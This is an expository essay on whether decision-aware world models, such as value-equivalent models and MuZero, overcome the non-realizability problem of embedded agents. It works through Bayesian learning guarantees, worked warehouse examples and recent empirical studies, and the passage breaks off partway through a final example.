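# Whether decision-aware world models solve the non-realizability problem of embedded agents

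## Why can an agent not simply include its own world among its hypotheses?

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. Examples include a warehouse robot and a trading program whose orders move the prices it forecasts. Most of the theory of learning agents assumes that the agent stands outside its world, exchanges signals with it, and has a correct description of it among its hypotheses. The last assumption is hard to defend for an embedded agent, and its failure is called non-realizability. Decision-aware models, which come from reinforcement learning, may offer a way out. Engineers can train or judge these models by their effect on the agent's choices, regardless of how well they predict everything else, so the models seem not to need a correct description of the world. Whether they solve the problem depends on what goes wrong without a correct description, and on why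 an embedded agent lacks one.

### The learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. For the warehouse robot, the state might be the positions of the robot and the shelves, the actions might be its movements, and the reward might be one point per parcel delivered. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation, and has to choose its actions based on the history of what it has seen and done.

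A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The value function of a policy gives, for each state s, the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that follows the policy from there:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The agent's model of the world takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state and the reward, so the agent can compare policies without trying them out.

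The agent does not know at the start which model is right. It has a hypothesis class, which is the set of worlds or models it can consider. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. Hypotheses that predicted the observation well become more probable relative to the others.

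### What a correct hypothesis buys

Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a correct description of the true environment. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero, however small. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the merging-of-opinions theorem, which implies that the predictions of a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth converge to the true probabilities, even if the world is not stationary and never repeats itself. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the agent's expected prediction loss, added up over all time, is at most log(1/w). A prior probability of one in a thousand therefore limits this total to about ten bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.

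This guarantee is strong, but it covers only predictions along the path the agent actually takes. The agent may still be wrong about what would have happened under another policy, and it may still act badly. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses worlds where one wrong action does permanent damage. A Bayesian agent there avoids actions that look dangerous, never explores enough to correct its prior, and can fall short of the best policy forever, even if its prior contains a grain of truth. So although most guarantees about learning agents start from realizability, it does not ensure good behaviour by itself.

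### A coin that comes in runs

The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a small example of what can happen when the assumption fails. An agent watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the outset. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (h + 1)/(N + 2) as the probability of heads on the next flip after h heads in N flips. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it.

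Suppose instead that the coin alternates between heads and tails. No hypothesis in the class describes such a coin, yet the estimate settles at 1/2, the best approximation in the class. Whether this is good enough depends on the agent's task. The agent can use 1/2 to predict correctly that 50 of the next hundred flips will be heads, but if it has to predict each flip, it will do no better than chance, even though the pattern is simple.

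Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the first seven flips the agent has seen five heads, and Laplace's rule gives (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 2/3, for heads. The estimate falls over the next eight flips, which are all tails, but by the time it firmly favours tails, a run of 16 heads is about to begin.

| Flips so far | Latest run | Estimate for heads | Next run | Flips until the estimate is back at 1/2 |
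|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 heads | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 15 | 8 tails | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 31 | 16 heads | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 63 | 32 tails | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads | 21 |

More data does not help. At the end of every run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the face that is about to stop appearing, and it keeps that probability above one half for about a third of the next run. Because the runs get longer, the agent is wrong for longer each time.

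A Bayesian agent's predictions keep one guarantee even when none of its hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agents, treats hypotheses as experts among whom the agent divides its trust. If the prior gives an expert probability p, the agent's probability for any sequence of observations is at least p times the expert's, so its log probability never falls more than log(1/p) behind. Laplace's rule has a similar guarantee relative to the best fixed bias. But no fixed bias predicts the runs, so the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as a forecaster that predicts them badly. Demski and Garrabrant note that, beyond this relative accuracy, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages or hidden variables may be arbitrarily bad, and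 it may mistake the causal structure of the world.

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the learning theory infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that some guarantees still hold for a misspecified prior if the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a stable distribution. The alternating coin has stable frequencies, unlike the coin with doubling runs. Kosoy considers ergodicity too strong an assumption for realistic cases, because nothing interesting happens any more in a physical system that has fully settled.

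### Why an embedded agent lacks a true hypothesis

The agent would soon learn the coin's pattern if its class of hypotheses were enlarged to include "runs that double in length". AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, takes this remedy to the extreme with a prior that covers every computable environment. Its predictions keep up with those of any computable predictor, but Demski and Garrabrant note that the proofs that its actions are good assume the true environment is in the class. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it gets its breadth by being far bigger than any world it considers. An embedded agent cannot do that, for reasons that call for different remedies.

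The simplest obstacle is size. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a finite automaton running inside a world capable of any computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. The paper proves that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so some patterns of input and output are beyond it. The proof is about behaviour, but the agent has to store its hypotheses in the same finite memory. Size would be a problem even for an agent outside its world, such as a person playing a computer game with too much in it to remember. More memory reduces the problem, as does leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the agent's choices.

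Another problem is that the world contains the agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that "an agent can't fit inside its own head": a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which alone would take up all the room the agent has. Kosoy gives the argument in terms of computation. A Bayesian agent has to work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the whole agent. A world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent does, so the agent cannot have an exact hypothesis about that world. This limit is called irreflexivity. On this view, a Bayesian agent is mistakenly certain from the start that the world is computationally simple, because all its hypotheses are.

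When an agent's hypotheses must cover the agent itself, the truth can also depend on those hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the route of a road under construction, while the builders look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong. Agents that plan using their own predictions face a milder version of this problem. As Meulemans and colleagues observe, such an agent's policy depends on its prior, and the policy is part of the universe that the agent is trying to predict. A designer who changes the prior therefore changes the true universe. This means the designer cannot always find the true hypothesis first and then add it to the hypothesis class, because adding it may change what is true.

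*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that learning can fail even when the observations are very simple. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. The process that picks the actions lies outside the hypothesis class. In the test world, each observation copies the action before it, but for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident of this. The failure comes entirely from the actions. This is a worst-case result, and the agent's own policy might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic computable environment.

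Finally, the world may contain other agents that model this one. Assuming that one of the agent's hypotheses is true can then be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round although both do better if both cooperate. They consider the class of policies that cooperate until some set round, or until the opponent defects, and always defect after that. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent from this class will itself play a policy from the class, so two such players can have correct hypotheses about each other. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. The players then lose the grain of truth, because their hypotheses don't include the policy their opponent actually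 plays. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other. Kosoy concludes more generally that an agent cannot predict anything that can predict it.

Idealised agents can avoid this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to beliefs about them. It uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may call the same oracle, and which answer at random when a fixed answer would create a paradox. Exact mutual prediction is therefore not contradictory in itself. But agents built on these oracles need unlimited computing power, which an agent inside a physical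 world does not have.

### Can a part describe the whole?

A program can contain a complete description of itself, which is a good objection to the claim that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, if that claim is taken literally. A program that prints its own source code is called a quine, and the technique is so well established that Leike and colleagues use it in passing, as do Demski and Garrabrant when they write out a toy agent and a toy universe whose programs refer to each other. A description can also be smaller than the thing it describes. A vast but regular world may have a short description that leaves a gap where the description itself is stored and gives a rule for filling it. Most conceivable worlds will not compress in this way, because there are fewer short descriptions than large worlds, but the agent needs to describe only the world it lives in.

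Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The agent would then have the true hypothesis but be unable to use it, since Bayesian updating requires a probability for the agent's observations under each hypothesis. A quine does not supply that probability. An agent that tries to predict its next action by running its own code to the end will reach the same step inside the simulation, then again inside that one, and so on without end. The argument from size is therefore weaker than it sounds, but quines do little to answer the argument from computation.

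However, a reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* asks why a learner should have to run its hypotheses at all. Suppose that an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points and links. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner presumably cannot evaluate either hypothesis in general. But it can still learn which one is true by asking for the number assigned to a network of n points in which every pair is linked. The answer is n if the first hypothesis is true and 1 if the second is.

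The reply in the same discussion accepts the example but calls it contrived. Realizability would require a hypothesis class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. Designers build learning agents because they do not know most of what the agent will need to know, so the class has to be very broad. It is extremely implausible that such a broad class could be learnable and also contain the exact world. This seems right, but it shows only that embedded agents with limited resources in a world like ours very probably have no true hypothesis, which is weaker than a theorem about all agents in all worlds. A guarantee that holds only when the agent has a true hypothesis is still worth little to such agents.

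### What would count as a solution

Two lines of work try to avoid the need for an exact model of the world. Decision-aware modelling requires less accuracy. Under value equivalence, for example, a model only has to match the world in certain value calculations. Infra-Bayesianism still aims for a true hypothesis but allows it to be incomplete. It does this with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that leave parts of the world unspecified.

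Either approach should come with a guarantee about the agent's reward that does not assume that its hypotheses include a true model. The usual measure is regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark such as the best policy in some class. The guarantee can rest on a weaker assumption than realizability if an embedded agent can be expected to meet it. A benchmark is useful only if matching it is worth something to the agent. For example, the agent that watched the runs gained nothing by matching the best fixed bias.

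The guarantee should also hold when the agent influences the world, including when the world responds to the agent's policy and not only to its actions. The road builders who read the map respond this way, and so does a rival who can predict the agent. The guarantee should also cover the agent's own computation, because an embedded agent's planning and learning take time and memory, are events in the world that it has to predict, and will change what it does later.

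## How can a model ignore most of the world and still choose well?

Engineers developed decision-aware models to address a practical fault in how they trained ordinary world models. They usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, without considering the planner, the program that will use the model to search for rewarding actions. A perfect model would suit any planner, but an imperfect one has errors somewhere, and this training does nothing to keep them out of the predictions that determine what the agent does.

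### When better prediction does not help

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem objective mismatch: engineers optimise one quantity, here predictive accuracy, hoping to improve another, here reward. The team trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated runner. They compared the reward a planner earned using each model with the model's likelihood, the probability it gave to observed transitions. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more. This trend did not hold on data that covered more of the state space.

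The team also damaged a good cartpole model on purpose. An optimiser adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Because the team searched for a bad model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, but it does show that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to poor decisions. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies that researchers have proposed since. Many of them change the model's training objective.

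### Counting only the errors that change values

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. The standard loss for a model that predicts probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of next states and the predicted one. Every difference between the two distributions adds to it. In 2017 Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which counts a difference only if it changes the expected value of the next state. For a state s, an action a and a value function V, the loss is

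L(s, a) = ( Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) − Σ p̂(s′|s, a) V(s′) )²

where p is the true probability of the next state s′, p̂ is the model's, and both sums run over all next states. Suppose that a warehouse robot will find either a red parcel, with probability 0.9, or a blue one, and that its model has the two probabilities the wrong way round. If both outcomes are worth 5, the expected value is 5 either way and the loss is zero. If red is worth 5 and blue is worth 1, the true expected value is 4.6, the model's is 1.4, and the loss is 3.2², or about 10.

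V is unknown while the model is being learned. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Farahmand's two ways to handle this. The original method takes the worst case over a class of value functions. The iterative version, from 2018, trains the model on the agent's current estimate of V, uses the model to update that estimate, and repeats.

Taking the worst case makes the loss cautious, but *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) points out that it still fits the planner's needs more closely than the KL divergence does. A model with a small KL divergence has roughly correct expectations for every bounded function of the next state, and the planner needs only those in the class. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this approach with models that learn by reconstructing images, whose loss includes every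 visual detail, even those unrelated to reward.

### Value equivalence

Farahmand's loss gives a way to train a model. Value equivalence says which models would be good enough. It relies on the Bellman operator, the one-step calculation from which planners build up value functions. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator T_π produces a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

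Here A is the action that π takes in state s, r(s, A) is the expected immediate reward, and S′ is the next state. If a planner starts from any v and applies T_π repeatedly, its estimate approaches V_π, the policy's value function. A model has its own Bellman operator, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the true ones.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if

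T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results from either model, so the designer can choose whichever is easier to learn or store. As the sets grow, fewer models give the same results, until only the true model remains. The training loss is the total difference between T_π v and T̃_π v over both sets.

An example in the paper's appendix has three states and two actions, a and b. The agent earns 1 each time it enters state 1. Both actions lead from states 2 and 3 back to state 1, so the agent's choice matters only in state 1. Action a keeps it there with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4, so a is better. But every model in the agent's class must give states 1 and 3 the same probability, so none of them describes action a correctly.

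| Probabilities from state 1 | Action a, to states 1, 2, 3 | Action b, to states 1, 2, 3 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value-equivalence model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The maximum-likelihood model, which also minimises the KL divergence, gets the probability of state 2 exactly right but badly underestimates the chance of staying in state 1. The value-equivalence loss here uses a single function, equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, so minimising it brings the estimated chance of staying in state 1 as close to the truth as the class allows, regardless of the error for state 2. In the long run, always choosing a earns 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71, per step, while always choosing b earns 1/(2 − 0.4), or about 0.63.

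The agent chooses correctly here even though its model class contains neither the true model nor a value-equivalent one. An embedded agent would want this, but the example depends on choosing a function that picks out the state where the reward is.

### Correct values for every policy

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its correct value function:

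Ṽ_π = V_π for every π in Π

where Ṽ_π is the value function of π according to the model. This is weaker than asking for correct one-step results on all functions, because errors in the individual steps can cancel out. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a model moved the agent diagonally between squares, which the real environment does not allow, yet it gave every policy the correct value.

Such a model is still good enough for planning. Call a policy deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. The paper proves that if a model gives the correct value function for every deterministic policy, then an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the core of the argument is short. These problems always have an optimal policy that is deterministic. Let π* be one for the real environment and π̃ one for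 the model. Then, in every state s,

V_π̃(s) = Ṽ_π̃(s) ≥ Ṽ_π*(s) = V_π*(s).

The two equalities hold because the model has the right values for both policies, and the inequality holds because π̃ is optimal in the model. So π̃ does at least as well in the real environment as the best policy there.

Grimm and colleagues argue that, without further information about the environment, a model must be right about every deterministic policy, because any policy it might get wrong could be the only optimal one. A grid of 68 squares with four possible moves has 4⁶⁸ deterministic policies, more than 10⁴⁰. Knowing that part of the world is irrelevant can greatly reduce the number of policies the model must get right.

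### A parcel and ten lights

Suppose the state of a warehouse consists of one relevant bit, x, and ten irrelevant bits, y. x records whether the robot is holding a parcel, and y records which of ten ceiling lights are on. The robot has two actions, "fetch" and "deliver". Fetching with empty hands succeeds with probability 0.8. Delivering a parcel earns a reward of 1 and leaves the robot with empty hands. Fetching while holding a parcel, or delivering without one, changes nothing. The lights may respond to the robot, but they affect neither the reward nor what happens to the parcel.

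There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, states. For each combination of state and action, a full transition model needs the probabilities of 2,048 next states. Because these add up to one, 2,047 of them are free. With S states and A actions, the number of free parameters is

(S − 1) × S × A = 2,047 × 2,048 × 2 = 8,384,512.

A model of x alone has two states, so the same formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 parameters. Each is the probability of holding a parcel at the next step, given one combination of x and action. The table of expected rewards also shrinks from 4,096 entries to 4.

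The small model gives the right value to every policy that depends only on x. In the full world, the value of such a policy satisfies

V(x, y) = Σₐ π(a|x) [ r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′|x, a) Σ q(y′) V(x′, y′) ]

where the last two sums run over x′ and y′, and q(y′) is the probability of the next pattern of lights, which may depend on x, y, a and x′ in any way at all. Now try a solution that does not depend on the lights, V(x, y) = u(x). The innermost sum becomes u(x′) times the total probability of all patterns of lights, which is 1. The equation reduces to

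u(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) [ r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′|x, a) u(x′) ]

which is exactly the equation for the value of the policy in the small model. Since γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, so the values agree. For example, take the policy that fetches with empty hands and delivers otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Its value is about 4.19 with empty hands and 4.77 with a parcel, under all 1,024 patterns of lights.

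The full world has 2²⁰⁴⁸ deterministic policies, and only four of them depend on x alone. The robot loses nothing by considering just those four. If it picks the best action in each state instead of following a fixed policy, the lights drop out of the equation in the same way, so no policy that uses the lights can do better. Grimm and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result about irrelevant variables. If no policy's value in the set depends on y, a properly value-equivalent model can give y any behaviour. A model that must be correct about all functions over one step, however, must also describe y correctly.

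The lights do not have to follow a rule that the robot could learn. One of them might go on and off in runs that double in length, like the coin flips that kept misleading the Bayesian agent. The calculation would still hold, because the probabilities of the next pattern add up to 1 whatever they depend on. Grimm and colleagues base their argument on limited capacity and do not discuss embedded agents, but the example shows why their idea appeals to anyone who worries about non-realizability, because the robot needs no hypothesis about the lights. This depends on the lights being irrelevant. If the robot fetched less reliably in a dark aisle, the four numbers would combine situations that call for different predictions.

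### MuZero's loss

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It has to find a useful description of the state by itself, whereas the warehouse robot started with a list of relevant variables. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero's model, which consists of three learned functions. The first turns past observations, such as images of an Atari screen, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns its estimated value and a probability for each move. To choose a move, MuZero searches through the hidden states that would follow from different sequences of actions.

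In training, the model starts from a recorded position and predicts K steps ahead, given the actions that were really taken. The original experiments used K = 5. The loss is

Σ [ ℓʳ(u_k, r_k) + ℓᵛ(z_k, v_k) + ℓᵖ(π_k, p_k) ] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps k from 0 to K. The model's predictions for step k are the reward r_k, the value v_k and the move probabilities p_k, and each ℓ measures the error in one of them. The target for the reward is u_k, the reward the agent received. The target for the value, z_k, is the final result in board games; in Atari games it combines the next few rewards with a later estimate from the search. The target for the move probabilities, π_k, comes from the search itself. The last term discourages large network weights θ.

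MuZero's loss has no term comparing a predicted image with a real one, and its hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game. It still equalled its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds per move worked as well with its learned model as with a perfect one, even though it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

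Grimm and colleagues connected this loss to proper value equivalence in 2021. They consider the policy π that MuZero is currently following and measure the model's error as the distance between V_π and the result of applying the model's Bellman operator to V_π K times. They then show that

(error for π)² ≤ C × (expected MuZero loss)

for some constant C, so reducing MuZero's loss lowers a ceiling on the error. The derivation simplifies MuZero in several ways. It uses squared errors throughout, treats the value estimate from the search as equal to the network's own, and assumes that the value error in any state is at most a fixed multiple of its average over the states that π visits.

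The bound also covers only one policy, but the proof that planning is optimal requires correct values for all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies and adding a loss term for their values, which raised the median Atari score by a small but significant amount. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tests how trained models perform on unfamiliar policies.

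MuZero's loss has another weakness when the model makes random predictions. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) places this loss in a family that also includes Farahmand's iterative loss. Training often compares one sampled prediction with one sampled outcome. Suppose the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Samples from a correct model will differ from the real outcome 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42). A model that always predicts 1 will be wrong only 30% of the time, so it will have the lower loss even though it puts the expected value at 1 instead of 0.7. The paper proposes drawing several predictions from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss.

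Most systems of this type avoid the problem by using deterministic models, which return a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can give the correct expected value one step ahead, even in a random world, if the world and the value function are suitably continuous. For example, if the possible outcomes are worth 0 and 1 and the expected value is 0.7, the model can return an intermediate state worth exactly 0.7. The proof does not cover predictions over several steps. In simulation experiments, the variance correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on humanoid tasks but made less difference on tasks with a dog.

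### Models that are too small

The original argument for value equivalence was that it makes better use of a model's limited capacity. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues tested this on three small tasks. In "four rooms", an agent moves through a grid of 68 squares towards a rewarding corner, and one move in ten goes astray. In "catch", which has 250 states, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The third task was cart-pole. In each run, the researchers collected data by acting at random, then learned the transition probabilities either by maximum likelihood or with the value-equivalence loss. They learned rewards the same way in both cases. They then built a policy from the model and measured how well the policy did in the real environment.

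The researchers limited the models' capacity by limiting their rank. In four rooms, a full model has a 68 × 68 table of probabilities for each action. In a model of rank k, this table is the product of a 68 × k table and a k × 68 table, as if every move passed through one of k intermediate clusters. For cart-pole, which has continuous states, they put a similar limit on the layers of a neural network.

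In the first set of experiments, on four rooms and catch, the set 𝒱 consisted of the value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalence models led to better policies in every comparison, with 30 runs per setting, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was most restricted. A real learner would not have these value functions, because they came from the true environment. A second set of experiments, on catch and cart-pole, used only functions that the agent itself could represent, and value equivalence again did better overall. The second set is more relevant to an agent that has to learn everything from inside its world, though the tasks in both sets are tiny by present standards.

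### Do decision-relevant errors predict good planning?

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied whether an engineer can tell from a model's errors how well an agent will plan with it. They built a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a flickering bit and two moving distractors, and have no effect on the task. The researchers made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules, trained seven neural networks, and used the same type of planner with all 55 models.

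| Where the researchers added noise | Total prediction error | Decision-relevant error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mainly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

Two models with almost the same total error differed by 60 percentage points in success. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. When the researchers changed the task so that the colour determined which of two goals was safe, noise on the colour cut the success rate from 97% to 82%.

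Much of the main result follows from the design, because the planner read only the relevant numbers and scored them with the exact optimal values, so noise elsewhere could not affect its choices. The seven trained networks are a harder test, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time. It was trained without the irrelevant numbers, and its multi-step predictions drifted away from its training data.

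Another network was trained only on random actions, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, and it never succeeded. A model can have a small average error and still be wrong at the one moment that decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate from data which numbers were relevant, but failed, so their measure works only when someone already knows which ones are.

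In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) study larger models that predict in a learned hidden space, as MuZero does, but train on prediction error. They start many candidate action sequences from the same position and split the model's error into a shared part, which shifts the predicted outcomes of all candidates equally, and a relative part, which distorts the differences between candidates.

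A model can get the differences between outcomes right and still lead a planner to the wrong action, because an error shared by all its predictions can change which outcome looks closest to the goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and actions A and B lead to 1 and 2, so A is better. If the model adds 10 to both, it predicts 11 and 12, and A still looks better. If it subtracts 3 from both, it predicts −2 and −1, and B looks better, even though the error is much smaller.

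Min and colleagues tested four families of models on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, reaching with an arm and moving a cube. For each task they used 256 starting positions and 300 candidate sequences per start. The shared part was the larger source of squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then replaced one part at a time with its true value, which requires access to the real outcomes. In 6 of those 14 combinations, correcting the relative part produced a better ranking of the candidates and a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. No combination showed a reliable advantage for correcting the shared part. In a separate experiment with a fifth model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so engineers cannot assume that the same correction is always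 best.

Correct predictions are not always enough either. When the researchers gave LeWorldModel's planner the candidates' real outcomes instead of the predicted ones, the rank correlation between its scores and the physical distance to the goal rose from 0.19 to 0.63 on block pushing. On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero because distance in the hidden space was almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its target.

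Finally, Min and colleagues tried to train better models, in 72 runs covering six training objectives, four tasks and three random seeds. Some objectives reduced the error in the relative part. The researchers then ran 256 episodes per task of closed-loop tests, in which the agent acts, observes the result and plans again. They compared two of the new objectives with ordinary training of the same length, and every interval for the difference in success included zero. On the reaching task, for example, one objective reduced the error in the relative part by about 8%, while success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5. The tests therefore don't show whether the improved predictions help or harm an agent that replans as it acts.

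## Does the guarantee still require a correct model within the agent's reach?

The proof that planning with a properly value-equivalent model is optimal assumes that the agent has such a model. An embedded agent lacks a true model of its world, so the proof helps only if a value-equivalent one is easier to obtain.

There is a strong case that this requirement is easier to meet, because only one model is true but many can be value equivalent. A full-sized model of the warehouse with ten lights has 8,384,512 free transition probabilities. If it only has to give the right probability of holding a parcel at the next step, that fixes one number for each of the 4,096 combinations of state and action and leaves the other 8,380,416 free. The agent's class needs to contain just one of these models, or the much smaller model with four probabilities.

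An agent trained by maximum likelihood can also miss an exactly value-equivalent model that its class contains, as Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020. This agent faces a non-realizable problem by the usual standard, but its class already contains a model that is good enough by the standard of value equivalence, so it only needs a different way of searching.

### How the full demand returns

This advantage lasts only as long as the designer limits the policies and functions that the model must get right. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include all policies and all functions, the class of value-equivalent models contains only the true model or is empty. To see why, take the policy that always chooses action a, and a function v that equals 1 in state s′ and 0 everywhere else. The Bellman operator gives

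(T_π v)(s) = r(s, a) + γ p(s′|s, a).

If v is 0 everywhere, the same calculation gives r(s, a) alone. A model that matches the world in both calculations must therefore have the right reward and the right probability of reaching s′, and the same test works for every action and every next state. So if the agent's model class lacks the true model, it also lacks a value-equivalent one, and the guarantee again requires realizability.

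It does not take many policies and functions to get there. Suppose that the rewards are known and that there are S states and A actions, so a model is a table of S × S × A probabilities. Each pair of a policy and a function adds one linear equation per state. With m policies and k functions, the number of dimensions in which the model can still vary is at most

S × S × A − S × m × k = S(SA − mk).

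The functions must be linearly independent, so k cannot exceed S. The policies' action probabilities must also be linearly independent in every state, so m cannot exceed A. In the warehouse, S is 2,048 and A is 2, so two policies, one for each action, are enough to cover all policies.

| Functions that the model must get right | Dimensions left, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 8,384,512 |
| 2 (a constant, and whether the robot holds a parcel) | 8,380,416 |
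| 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| 2,048 | 0 |

The constant function only requires that probabilities add up to one. Each further function removes 4,096 dimensions. An agent with one narrow purpose therefore has a lot of freedom, which shrinks to nothing if the agent must be able to evaluate anything.

Proper value equivalence avoids the collapse because it pairs each policy only with its own value function. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model is properly value equivalent exactly when T̃_π V_π = V_π for every policy π in the set. A function that picks out one state matters only if it is some policy's value function, so several models can satisfy this condition even when the set includes all policies.

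In a particular world, however, the model may have less freedom than this suggests. If the set includes a policy of fetching only when a certain light is on, that policy's value depends on how the light behaves, so the model must get that right too. The robot could ignore the lights earlier because none of its four policies used them. A designer can safely limit the robot to those four only if they already know that the lights are irrelevant.

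### When the parity of the lights matters

A small change to the warehouse makes the lights relevant. Suppose that a robot with empty hands tries to fetch a parcel and reaches the shelf one step later. It succeeds with probability 0.8, as before, if an even number of lights is on when it arrives, and always fails otherwise. Each attempt lowers the reward by 0.1, so the robot should wait whenever the number will be odd at the next step. It can wait by choosing "deliver", which does nothing without a parcel.

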